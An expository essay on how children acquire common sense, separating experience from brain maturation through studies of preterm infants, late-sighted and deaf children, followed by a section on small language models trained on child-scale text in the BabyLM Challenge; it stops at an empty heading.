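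A friend who looks for her keys in the wrong drawer is acting on a false belief. In the usual test of whether children understand such beliefs, a boy named Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. Four- and five-year-olds often say the cupboard, but three-year-olds typically say the drawer, which they would say only half the time if they were guessing.

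Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, combined 178 studies to test whether three-year-olds understand beliefs but find the task confusing, as some psychologists think. At two and a half, children got more than 80% of the questions wrong. They reached 50% correct at three years and eight months, and continued to improve. Some changes to the task helped, such as saying that the mother wanted to trick Maxi, but children still went from mostly wrong to mostly right as they got older. The same shift appeared in every country with enough data, though at somewhat different ages. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding of belief really changes.

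Children make the same mistake about their own earlier beliefs. In another version of the task, a child opens a crayon box and finds sweets inside. The child then has to say what someone else will expect to find in the box, and what they expected themselves before opening it. Sobel, a psychologist at Brown University, reports that answers to both questions improve between the ages of three and four.

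Experiments that measure where infants look, or for how long, suggest that children understand false beliefs much earlier. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman reached for a toy where it really was than when she reached where she had last seen it. If infants already understood beliefs, those who did well on such tests might be expected to do well later. Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues tested infants at 14 and 18 months and again at four or five, and their first experiment found no link (*Testing the stability of theory of mind*, 2020). In 2018, Louisa Kulke and colleagues repeated four experiments that used eye movements to test for understanding of false beliefs. Only one gave the original result, and it no longer did once they removed flaws in its design. The evidence that infants understand false beliefs is therefore much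 weaker than the evidence that four-year-olds do.

Even success at four may overstate what children know. A child could pass the Maxi test with the rule that people who miss something get it wrong. That rule fails if the mother puts the chocolate back before Maxi returns, because he will look in the right place. Pesch, Semenov and Carlson note in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* (2020) that many four- and five-year-olds fail tests in which the person's belief is true. The children may lack a full concept of belief, or they may wonder why an adult is asking something so obvious.

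Children's understanding of other people keeps developing after age five. A common scale puts understanding false belief fourth of six steps, before hidden emotions and sarcasm, according to *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals*. Learning to use this understanding takes longer still. In 2010, Iroise Dumontheil and colleagues asked 177 girls and women aged seven to 27 to move objects on shelves, following the instructions of a "director" who could not see all of them. Adults were better than 14- to 17-year-olds at ignoring the objects the director couldn't see. The two groups did equally well when the rule was to ignore objects on a grey background, so the teenagers' difficulty was specific to taking another person's view.

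### Tall glasses and bent wires

Piaget's conservation task tests whether children know that an amount stays the same when only its shape changes. The child agrees that two identical glasses contain equal amounts of juice. The experimenter pours the juice from one into a taller, thinner glass and asks whether the amounts are still equal. Most five-year-olds say the taller glass has more. By about seven or eight, most children say the amounts are equal and can explain that the juice is higher but the glass is narrower.

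Asking the same question twice may suggest to a child that the first answer was wrong. In 1974, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson showed children aged four to six two equal rows of counters, then had a "naughty" teddy bear disarrange one of them. About 63% said the rows still had the same number, compared with 16% when the experimenter disarranged the row on purpose. However, Chris Moore and Douglas Frye reported in 1986 that the bear also made children more likely to say nothing had changed when it had changed the number. The bear may therefore distract children instead of revealing what they know. Piaget probably underestimated young children, but nobody has shown that most four-year-olds fully understand conservation.

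The delay between knowing something and using it is longer in practical problems. In 2002, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket out of a tube. Beck, Apperly and colleagues gave children a similar problem in *Making tools isn't child's play* (2011). Four- to seven-year-olds chose the hook when they could choose between tools, but three- to five-year-olds consistently failed when they had to make a hook themselves.

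In a review of this research, Rawlings (2022) reports that fewer than a tenth of British children under five made a hook, about half of seven- to eight-year-olds succeeded, and almost a third of 11-year-olds still failed. Beck and colleagues describe eight-year-olds as performing at a mature level, but Cognition and Culture cites success rates from their own work of just over half at eight and 80% at ten, which are hard to reconcile with that description. *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge* reports that toolmaking improves until the age of 16 to 17.

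The University of Birmingham, where some of this research took place, suggests that the hardest part of making the hook is thinking of the solution unaided. Most children could make the hook after watching someone else do it, so their hands were skilful enough. They had also bent the wire beforehand, according to *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, so they knew it would keep its shape. Bushman children in Africa did no better, although they grow up with fewer ready-made tools. Children aged four to seven succeeded more often if they had first used a ready-made hook. Choosing between a hook and a straight wire takes one bit of information, whereas someone with only a wire has to search through everything they could do with it.

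Young children are more inventive than older people in some ways. They did better than adults at working out how Gopnik's unusual blicket machine worked, and *Where innovations flourish* cites other problems on which five-year-olds beat older children, including some that require a new use for a familiar object. In those problems, previous knowledge can hinder the solver and the materials are in front of the child, whereas making a hook requires the child to imagine a tool that is not there.

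### Planning and self-control

Executive function is the set of abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, such as holding information in mind, switching between rules and suppressing an automatic response. Most five-year-olds can switch from sorting cards by colour to sorting them by shape when an experimenter asks, but many three-year-olds go on sorting by colour, even though they can state the new rule.

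Executive function may help children understand other minds too, since a child has to ignore where the chocolate really is to say where Maxi will look. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate link between the two abilities. The link was similar across cultures. It does not show which ability helps the other.

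The best evidence for older children is *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023). It combines four American datasets of 196, 588, 831 and 9,151 people, 10,766 in all, aged eight to 35. The participants did 17 tasks between them. In one, a light appears to one side, and the participant has to suppress the urge to look at it and look the other way instead.

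Earlier studies often assumed a particular shape for development, such as a straight line. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues fitted flexible curves and calculated the slope at every tenth of a year. They counted an ability as still changing at an age if the 95% confidence interval for the slope excluded zero. Of 23 measures of speed and accuracy, 20 changed with age, and nearly all followed a similar course:

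- From 10 to 15, accuracy rose by an average of 0.14 standard deviations a year, and response times fell by 0.18.
- From 15 to 18, several measures still improved, but more slowly.
- From 18 to 20, performance levelled off at the adult level.

Two of the datasets followed the same people over time, so the pattern is not just a difference between generations. But the tasks took place in quiet laboratories, without friends or strong emotions. In a 2019 study of more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, Grace Icenogle and colleagues found that reasoning and memory reached adult levels at about 16, while restraint and resistance to peer pressure continued to improve after 18. A teenager may therefore know as well as an adult why something is dangerous and still do it.

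### Learning from other people

In the hook experiment, a short demonstration let children do what would otherwise have taken years of development. *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task* uses the term "innovation gap" for the difference between what children can learn from others and what they can invent. It compares toolmaking to tying shoelaces, which children have the motor skills to do but are unlikely to learn without close observation or instruction.

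Children copy even steps that seem unnecessary. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included poking a stick into the top, which did nothing. When the box was transparent, so that the step was visibly useless, the chimpanzees tended to skip it, but the children still copied it. Such copying is an inefficient way to open a box, but it lets children acquire customs and techniques before they understand the reasons for them.

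Language lets children learn about things they can't see or discover from ordinary experience, such as that germs cause disease or that the Earth is round. Psychologists call this learning from testimony. Preschoolers trust some people's testimony more than others'. In a 2004 experiment by Melissa Koenig and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds heard one adult name familiar objects correctly and another fail to. Those who noticed the difference preferred to learn new words from the accurate adult. Children also fit what they hear to what they already believe. In 1992, Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer found that some American schoolchildren pictured the Earth as a hollow ball with people living on a flat surface inside it.

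Questions let children choose what they are told about. In 2007, Michelle Chouinard reported that four children recorded at home asked an average of 107 questions an hour while talking with adults. Most of the questions were requests for information, and the children often persisted if they did not get it. An answer adds only a few words to what a child hears, but they are about something the child wants to know.

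### School apart from age

Older children have usually had more schooling, so a simple comparison of ages cannot separate the two. School entry dates help, because a child born just before the cut-off starts a year earlier than one born just after it, though they are almost the same age. In 1989, Sorel Cahan and Nora Cohen used this to analyse the scores of more than 11,000 pupils in the fourth to sixth grades in Jerusalem. In effect, they fitted

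score = *a* + *b* × age + *c* × years of schooling,

where the sudden rise in scores at the cut-off gives *c*. Across 12 tests of reasoning and verbal ability, a year of schooling generally raised scores about twice as much as a year of age. The difference was larger for verbal tests.

In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of this kind with two other kinds, covering more than 600,000 people in all. Each extra year of education raised IQ scores by one to five points, depending on the kind of study. Studies based on entry dates gave the highest estimates, about five points, and studies of laws that kept pupils in school longer gave about two. Schooling has an effect of its own, but some of pupils' advantage may fade or reflect practice with school-like tests.

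Schooling seems to increase vocabulary partly through reading. In Germany, children's vocabulary hardly differed between the first and second grades, then grew by 10 to 19 words a day up to the eighth grade. Segbers and Schroeder suggest that first-graders do not yet read well enough to learn many words from books. In Brysbaert and colleagues' English data, most of the vocabulary difference between more and less educated people appeared during the years of study.

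Schooling also affects how people approach hypothetical questions. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told farmers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands, is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. Many who had never been to school replied that they had not been to Novaya Zemlya and could not say. They could reason well about things they knew, so their difficulty may have been in accepting the premises of a stranger's puzzle. So an ability that seems to come with adolescence can depend on what a culture teaches.

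### Common sense at five and competence at twenty

By the age of five, children typically have most of the basic common sense that children in very different societies acquire with little teaching. They still lack some of it, such as conservation, the understanding that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount. They also often fail to use what they know.

Over the next 15 years, children learn tens of thousands of words and the knowledge and customs of their culture, and they develop the control to plan and act on what they know. A competent adult can do without much of that knowledge, such as chemistry or sarcasm in another language, but not without the control. Adults do not leave a five-year-old in charge of a baby, even if the child understands perfectly well that babies can fall.

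By the fifth birthday, a child has been awake for about 20,600 hours and has heard some 20 to 40 million words. At 15 waking hours a day from then on, the total reaches about 100,000 hours by the age of 20, so basic common sense takes about a fifth of the experience a 20-year-old has had. What children learn in those first five years is also written down less often than what they learn later. Books explain chemistry at length but seldom mention that cups fall, because their authors assume that every reader learned this before learning to read.

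## Separating learning from growth

An ability that appears at age five may not require five years of experience. The child may have had enough experience by age two but needed three more years for part of the brain to mature.

Suppose a child has had enough experience for some ability *E* months after birth, and has a mature enough brain for it *M* months after birth. The ability appears at

max(*E*, *M*),

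the later of the two times. A child's age doesn't show whether experience or maturation came last. Researchers can't withhold experience from children or speed up their brains, so they study children in whom an early birth, an adoption or a disability has already separated the two.

### Babies born early

A baby born *w* months early starts to see and to hear clear speech *w* months ahead of schedule, with a less mature brain. Counting from birth, an ability should now appear at max(*E*, *M* + *w*). An ability that depends mainly on experience should appear at the usual time after birth, and one that depends on maturation should appear up to *w* months late. *Probing the Impact of Prematurity on Segmentation Abilities* (Berdasco-Muñoz, Biran and Nazzi, 2023) explains that researchers therefore compare preterm infants both with full-term infants of the same age since birth, who have been hearing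 speech for equally long, and with younger infants of the same age since the due date, whose brains are about equally mature.

In *Language acquisition in premature and full-term infants*, Peña, Pittaluga and Mehler (2010) played Spanish, Italian and Japanese to infants from Spanish-speaking homes and recorded their brain activity. Full-term infants showed a distinct response to Spanish at about six months. Infants born about three months early showed it only about nine months after birth, or six months after their due date, so three extra months of listening had made no measurable difference.

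The evidence on foreign speech sounds is less consistent. *Earlier Speech Exposure Does Not Accelerate Speech Acquisition* (2012) found that infants' brain responses to a foreign contrast weakened according to their age since the due date. But Gonzalez-Gomez, O'Brien and Harris got a different result in *The effects of prematurity and socioeconomic deprivation on early speech perception* (2020), using a behavioural test on 38 preterm and 38 full-term infants followed from seven and a half to 12 months after birth. Both groups stopped telling two Hindi consonants apart at a similar time after birth, but the preterm infants stopped telling two Cantonese tones apart later than the full-term infants. Infants from poorer families were delayed for the consonants but not for the tones.

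Those results suggest that the change for tones depends on maturation and the change for consonants on experience, although family income is only a rough guide to what an infant hears. *Does Electrophysiological Maturation Shape Language Acquisition?* (Menn, Männel and Meyer, 2023) proposes that infants learn slow patterns such as intonation first because fast brain rhythms develop later. If so, preterm infants should be late with consonants, which are among the fastest patterns in speech. The brain recordings from 2012 fit this prediction, but the behavioural results don't.

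Some early visual abilities depend more clearly on experience. *Gaze Following Is Accelerated in Healthy Preterm Infants* reports that seven-month-old preterm infants followed another person's gaze as well as full-term seven-month-olds, and did not perform like four-month-olds, whose brains were equally mature. In *Early-onset binocularity in preterm infants reveals experience-dependent visual development in humans*, Jandó, Mikó-Baráth and colleagues (2012) found that infants' ability to combine the images from their two eyes also depends on how long they have been seeing. But turning both eyes towards a near object and focusing on it seem to follow a built-in timetable. Horwood, Toor and Riddell (2015) reached this conclusion in *Convergence and Accommodation Development Is Preprogrammed in Premature Infants* after comparing 32 preterm and 45 full-term infants. Experience can therefore limit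 some visual abilities while maturation limits others.

A delay in preterm infants is harder to interpret than a lack of delay, because prematurity can itself cause difficulties. *Atypical perceptual narrowing in prematurely born infants* found that very preterm infants who could still tell foreign vowels apart at 12 months had weaker language at two. Hospital care also exposes preterm infants to a lot of noise and little speech, as *Absence of neural speech discrimination in preterm infants at term-equivalent age* notes, so they may learn less from their extra months of listening than the length of time suggests. Both problems could delay an ability that depends on experience, but neither can explain why preterm infants follow a gaze as early as they do.

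Even a lack of delay can be ambiguous if the test is too easy. Berdasco-Muñoz and colleagues found that, six months after birth, 19 preterm and 24 full-term infants from bilingual homes were equally good at picking out familiar words from French sentences. The preterm infants were then about four months past their due date, and full-term infants learning only French can already do this at that age, so the result fits both explanations.

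### Starting a new language at four

Some adopted children start learning a new language when their brains are much more mature than a baby's. In *Starting Over*, Snedeker, Geren and Shafto (2007) studied 27 children whom American families had adopted from China at ages two and a half to five and a half. Like infants, these children had to learn English from the people looking after them, with almost no translations or written text. Parents marked the words their child used on a checklist of 680, and the researchers compared the adopted children with younger children who knew a similar number of English words.

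After three months in the United States, the adopted children had vocabularies comparable to those of two-year-olds raised with English. A four-year-old is awake for about 1,150 hours in three months, while a child is awake for about 7,000 hours in the first two years. The adopted children therefore reached a similar level with about a sixth as much waking time in an English-speaking home.

They nevertheless learned the same kinds of words in the same order as infants do. At first they knew mostly nouns. Verbs and words such as "the" became more common as their vocabularies grew. Their sentences also became more complex at the same vocabulary sizes as infants' do. A four-year-old already understands running and giving, so a lack of concepts can't explain the shortage of verbs at the start.

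A better explanation is that learners need some words in order to learn others. Someone who knows no English can learn "banana" by noticing what people hold when they say it. Verbs are harder to learn this way because an action may be over before anyone names it, and a scene usually contains several actions. In experiments by Lila Gleitman and colleagues, adults tried to guess words that parents had said to their children. They could identify concrete nouns from the situation alone, but they needed information about the surrounding sentence to identify verbs.

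Most of the children in the 2007 study had already been in the country for months when it began, so it missed their first English words. *Disentangling the effects of cognitive development and linguistic expertise* (Snedeker, Geren and Shafto, 2012) followed nine preschoolers from soon after their arrival, along with 14 children adopted as infants. The preschoolers initially learned 85 words a month, compared with 23 for the children adopted as infants. Even so, at least eight of the nine preschoolers went through a stage of speaking English one word at a time. Most of them had already used sentences of four or five words in their first language. Both groups began to combine English words when they knew about 80 and did so regularly when they knew about 230.

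The preschoolers were clearly ahead of the infants on some abstract words. By the time they knew about 400 words, eight of the nine preschoolers had learned a word for the past or future, such as "yesterday", compared with only four of the 14 infants. The preschoolers also learned words such as "tired" and "naughty" almost twice as fast as the infants, though they had no advantage with colours. Infants may not yet grasp the concepts behind these words, or may find it hard to keep a past event in mind while someone talks about it. But the preschoolers may also have already known words for these concepts in Russian or Chinese.

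Earlier learning may also explain their speed. They had more mature brains than infants, but they had also already learned one language and spent about four years learning about the world. No comparison of this kind can separate maturity from earlier learning, because a four-year-old with no first language would have suffered severe deprivation. The samples are also small. The 2012 study began with twenty preschoolers, and only nine were in the final analysis.

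The similar order is easier to interpret than the difference in speed. Snedeker and colleagues conclude that immaturity need not explain why young children use few verbs or speak in single words. They accept that it may explain why a five-month-old does not speak at all.

### Sight after years of blindness

Children who gain sight late have brains as old as their peers' but very little visual experience. Since 2005, Project Prakash has sought out children in India born with treatable blindness, mostly from cataracts, and provided surgery. *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* (Sinha, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013), an overview of the project, reports that more than 400 children had received surgery.

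The project tested a question that William Molyneux put to John Locke in the 17th century: would a blind person who knew a cube and a sphere by touch recognise them on first seeing them? In 2011, Richard Held and colleagues reported on five patients aged eight to 17, who handled toy-like blocks soon after surgery. When the patients saw a block and then had to pick it out by sight from two, they were right 92% of the time. When they felt it first, they were right only 58% of the time, little better than guessing. Eight or more years of growth had not given them this ability, but Sinha and colleagues report that patients became proficient after as little as a week of sight, or about 100 waking hours.

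Other abilities improve at very different rates. According to *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, colour sensitivity reaches normal levels within days of surgery. In a study cited by *Impact of Congenital Visual Impairment on Early‐Life Exploration*, patients' timing when reaching for objects improved over about a year, but they still did not adjust their grip to an object's size as sighted people do. Visual sharpness and face recognition often remain impaired.

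In *The Role of Early Visual Experience in Cross‐Signal Dependency Detection*, Gupta, Vogelsang and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients could tell which signals belonged together. Two discs flashed for 20 seconds, and the patient said which was more in step with a flashing ring or a series of beeps. Fifteen patients who had gained sight between the ages of eight and 16, at least three years before the test, were right 77.7% of the time. People with normal vision, who saw a blurred version, were right 86.6% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Another 12 patients showed no clear improvement in the first month after surgery. This ability may take years of seeing to develop, though nobody has followed the same patients for that long.

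For faces, the timing of experience seems to matter as well as the amount. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a review from 2026, describes people born with cataracts that were removed at two to six months. They were still worse than others at telling faces apart, even though they had been able to see for nearly all their lives. The formula max(*E*, *M*) does not cover such cases, because it counts late experience the same as early experience.

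One possible reason is the order of the experience. A newborn's vision is blurred and improves over months, whereas an older child sees fairly sharply soon after surgery. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* suggests that starting with blurred images teaches the visual system to combine information across a large area, which helps with faces. If so, these children have missed a useful stage of training, and additional sharp images may not replace it.

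These studies have several weaknesses. Most of the children could see some light or movement before surgery, and many did not gain sharp vision afterwards. The children also came from very poor families, and *Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery* reports that regular schools refused to admit several of them even after they could see. Some studies tested only five patients. Rapid learning after surgery is good evidence that an older brain can still acquire an ability, but a lasting impairment could have several causes.

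### Growing up without sight or hearing

Children who remain blind show how much a person can learn without sight, though some of their early development is slower. In the 1970s, Selma Fraiberg reported that ten blind infants began reaching for objects by sound only towards the end of their first year, and walked about half a year later than sighted infants. An infant can see many things and where they are in a single glance, but can feel only one small area at a time.

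Blind children's language catches up quickly. In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl named Kelli, whose language was close to normal by age three. When someone told her to "look up", she raised her hands, while sighted children in blindfolds raised their faces. She had given "look" a meaning that made sense for someone who explores by touch.

Blind people also learn a great deal about what they can't see. In 2021, Judy Kim and colleagues found that adults who had been blind from birth often disagreed with sighted people about the colour of a particular thing. But both groups understood equally well that two bananas are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. People presumably learn this from conversation and from knowing what bananas and cars are for. Blind children can be slower to understand other people. In a 1998 study by Maggie Minter and colleagues,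 they did worse on false-belief tasks than sighted children with similar language ability.

Most of a blind child's common sense therefore develops without any of the estimated 86 terabytes of data that a sighted child receives through the eyes by age four. That data may still help sighted children learn faster. Blind children also benefit from other people's sight, since adults describe things to them, put objects in their hands and warn them about stairs.

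Helen Keller, the deafblind woman whom Turing mentioned, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. By then she had been awake for about 5,500 hours, long enough to learn a lot about objects and people. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand when she was six, and Keller later graduated from Radcliffe College. Because of those early months, her case does not show that a child can do without sight and hearing from birth. Children born deafblind often have other disabilities with the same cause, so slow progress in such a child does not show what the missing senses would have contributed.

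### Deafness with and without a language

Deaf children whose parents sign have a language from birth, and they produce and combine their first signs at about the same ages as hearing children do with words. Most deaf children, however, have hearing parents who don't already know a sign language, and many of these children go for years without a language they can fully perceive. Comparing the two groups helps to separate the effects of deafness from those of language deprivation.

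In 2007, Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight on false-belief tasks. Those with signing deaf parents did as well as hearing children, while those with hearing parents did worse. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* notes that children with delayed language also had difficulty with tasks that used few or no words. Trouble understanding the questions therefore doesn't fully explain their difficulty. Their scores were related to their vocabulary and to their understanding of sentences such as "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard", which can be true even if the chocolate is elsewhere.

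Better evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children at a school in Managua began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s. The first group had no existing sign language to learn from, and later groups learned from them and developed a richer version. In 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported testing signers from different groups on a false-belief task that required little language. Adults from the first group used few signs for thinking or knowing, and most failed the task, while younger signers did better. In the two years after the first test, some of the adults learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs also improved.

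Mature brains and more than twenty years of watching and dealing with other people did not give these adults an ability that most hearing children have by the age of five. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* came to a similar conclusion about deaf adults in Nicaragua who communicated with hearing people through their own gestures and had never joined a signing community. All these groups were small, and people without a shared language also miss schooling and many conversations. It is therefore uncertain whether the signs for mental states are essential, or whether people mainly need to talk about what others think.

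Early language may not remove every difference. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones on harder tasks, such as understanding sarcasm, and early signers had no clear advantage. The reviewers suspect the testing, which was probably in writing, put deaf participants at a disadvantage.

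The age at which people learn their first language has a lasting effect on their grammar. In 1990, Elissa Newport reported that deaf adults who had signed from birth had better command of American Sign Language than those who started at four to six, who did better than those who started after 12. All had been signing for decades, so lack of practice alone does not explain the gap. In 2002, Rachel Mayberry and colleagues compared two groups of people who had learned to sign at school age or later. Those who had gone deaf after learning to speak did much better than those who had grown up with little language. The main disadvantage was therefore having little language early in life, rather than starting to sign late. This helps explain why adopted preschoolers, who already had a first language, could learn English so quickly.

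### What limits each ability

The table sorts these abilities by what seems to limit them. "Both" means the child needs the relevant experience while the brain is at a suitable stage.

| Ability | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Following another person's gaze | Experience |
| Combining the images from two eyes | Experience |
| Matching a seen object to one known by touch | Experience, as little as a week |
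| Moving from nouns to verbs, and from single words to sentences | Experience of the language |
| Understanding false beliefs | Experience of language, and possibly maturation |
| Turning and focusing the eyes | Maturation |
| Telling one's own language from a similar one at six months | Maturation |
| Recognising faces as well as others do | Both |
| Full command of a first language's grammar | Both |
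| Ceasing to tell foreign consonants apart | Undecided |
| Learning words quickly | Undecided: maturation or earlier learning |
| Self-control in adolescence | Undecided |

The Nicaraguan adults show that maturation alone is not enough for understanding false beliefs. Nobody has tested whether experience alone is enough by giving a two-year-old the language of a four-year-old, so existing studies can't rule out that three-year-olds also have to wait for some part of the brain to develop.

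In the first five years, growth accounts for some of the delay, especially in infancy, but children can't acquire most of common sense by growing alone. The delay is also a poor measure of how much data they need. Late-sighted patients needed about 100 hours to connect sight with touch, and adopted children caught up with two-year-olds' English vocabulary in about 1,150 hours. Both groups had already spent years learning other things, so a learner starting from nothing might need far more.

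Studies of school entry dates suggest that after age five, experience matters more than growth for test scores. Vocabulary depends mostly on experience at any age, since nobody can know a word without having encountered it. Self-control may depend more on growth, because unlike vocabulary it stops improving by about age 20. But teenagers gain independence and responsibility while their brains are maturing, and no natural experiment has yet separated the effects of the two.

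## Language models trained on a child's amount of language

A child always grows while gaining experience, but a neural network does not grow. If researchers train one on the language a child hears, everything it learns comes from that language and from how they built and trained the network.

Much of this work addresses an argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky. In the 1960s, he pointed out that the sentences a child hears fit countless possible grammars, yet children arrive at the right one. He concluded that they are born with constraints that apply only to language. A language model starts with no such constraints. If it learns a rule of grammar from the language a child hears, then that rule can be learned from that input without innate grammar, although children may learn it in another way. If it fails, a different network or training method might still succeed with the same input.

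### The rules of the BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits training data to 100 million words in its main track and 10 million in a smaller one. A child who hears 1,000 to 2,000 words an hour will have heard 10 million words by an age between 18 months and three years.

Since 2025, the organisers have also limited how often a model can go through its text, in most cases to ten passes. According to Gul and colleagues, they did this because longer training had improved results in 2024, which favoured teams with more computers, and because hundreds of repetitions seemed unrealistic for a child. Even ten passes through 100 million words add up to a billion words, which a person would need 86 years to hear at Patel's rate of 2,000 an hour for 16 hours a day.

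Only part of the organisers' own 100-million-word collection is language a child would hear. Speech from recordings of young children makes up 28%, children's stories 26% and film subtitles 22%, and most of the rest is simplified Wikipedia articles and adult conversation. All of it is text, so the model doesn't have to find the words in a stream of sound. Entrants can also have a larger model write some of the training text. The limit counts that text but not the trillions of words the larger model may have learned from, so some entries benefit indirectly from far more data than a child has.

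### How the tests work

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. One pair is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". For a model that predicts the next token, the test adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn:

log *P*(sentence) = Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens).

The model gets the pair right if the grammatical sentence has the higher total. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses about 90% as the human level, based on the individual answers of 20 paid adults. The adults' combined judgement was right 96% of the time.

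EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) tests everyday knowledge in a similar way. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, and Ali turns left. A model should give the sentence "The piano is right of Ali" a higher probability than if Ali had turned right. The two versions use almost the same words, so knowing which words often occur together helps little. Adults get about 95% of the items right.

### Which methods have won

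The most successful method so far is GPT-BERT, which won both main tracks in 2024. It trains one network both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides. The organisers retrained it under the ten-pass limit as a baseline for 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat it. The winning entry on language tasks averaged 58.4, against 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT.

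In the 10-million-word track, the winner scored 58.3 and GPT-BERT 57.3. The winning method, AMLM, hides tokens more often when the network predicts them poorly, so that more of the training goes to what it has not yet learned. Another new track allowed feedback from a larger model. The winning model there wrote continuations of stories, which a Llama model from Meta scored for readability, coherence and creativity. The winner averaged 54.4 and the track's baseline 54.1, so feedback of this kind has so far been a poor substitute for more text.

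Training models to fill in hidden words also worked well in Chinese. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), the top two of 18 teams used models that read a whole sentence at once. This gives the models an advantage in judging finished sentences, but makes them less like a listener, who hears the words in order.

By September 2026, the top two teams on the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track were less than half a point apart. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, report an average of 42.25 for the leading entry and 41.80 for the best entry from another team. The 2025 figures cover a different set of tests, so the two years are not comparable. Qiushi Engine, an AI research system at Zhejiang University, developed the leading entry, reading the literature and designing the experiments itself. The leaderboard is separate from the awards at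 the challenge's workshop.

### More computation from the same text

With a fixed amount of text, a larger network eventually does worse, because it memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, looked for a way to add computation without adding parameters. A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. Their recursive version passes it through one layer again and again:

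*h*ᵣ = *F*(*h*ᵣ₋₁), for *r* = 1 to *R*.

Here *h*ᵣ is the network's internal representation of the text after *r* steps, and *F* is the shared layer. With 10 million words, 16 steps gave the best results. Across three tests, the recursive network averaged 45.8%, compared with 45.1% for the best standard network. With 100 million words, the averages were 63.9% and 63.5%. These gains are small, so extra computation of this kind makes up for very little of the missing data.

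The table gives scores for models trained within the ten-pass limit. The GPT-BERT scores are for a version trained mainly to predict the next token.

| Learner | Words of text | BLiMP | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 71.7% | 49.5% |
| AMLM | 10 million | 71.4% | 51.0% |
| Recursive transformer | 10 million | 72.2% | 52.0% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 79.3% | 52.3% |
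| Recursive transformer | 100 million | 80.7% | 55.0% |
| Adults | – | about 90% | about 95% |

GPT-BERT scored 86% on the grammar test BLiMP in 2024, but its developers were then allowed to make more passes over their training text, two-thirds of which came from educational web pages and synthetic text. According to Charpentier and colleagues, some small models match a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP. On tests of reading and reasoning, these small models remain well behind both the Llama model and people, even after extra training on each task.

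Models trained on so little text also cannot reliably learn a task from a prompt, an ability that makes large models useful. The organisers found this when they considered giving the models tasks through prompts instead of extra training. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the parts of a network that learn from prompts form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child who has heard a small fraction of that much language can learn a new board game from a short explanation.

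### Whether speech to children is better training text

Adults speak to small children in short, repetitive sentences about things nearby, which might make language easier to learn. In 2021, Philip Huebner and colleagues found that a model trained on such speech could learn more grammar than one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

In 2024, Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank tested whether speech to children is better training data than other text. They trained two kinds of language model on 29 million words of English speech to children, and compared them with models trained on film subtitles, Wikipedia, synthetic conversations and the BabyLM mixture. The models trained on speech to children did no better than the others. Feng and colleagues concluded that children's advantage comes mainly from how they learn rather than from better data.

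Later results are mixed. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared training on child-directed speech with training on Wikipedia in English, French and German, and found neither consistently better. In English, models trained on 4.3 million words of either scored 61% on BLiMP. But Bazin and colleagues describe a 2026 test, PoSH-Bench, on which models trained on 10 million words of mostly spoken language scored 65% and models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia scored 49%. That test covers a few constructions, such as questions, that may be more common in conversation than in an encyclopedia.

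Bazin and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effect. Speech to children may be no more informative than other text, in which case children must learn differently from these models. Or it may help children through something transcripts leave out, such as who is speaking. Transcripts also omit tone of voice and pointing. Tsimane children learn their language with very little speech addressed to them, so a learner that doesn't need such speech could still be like a child.

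### Order and repetition

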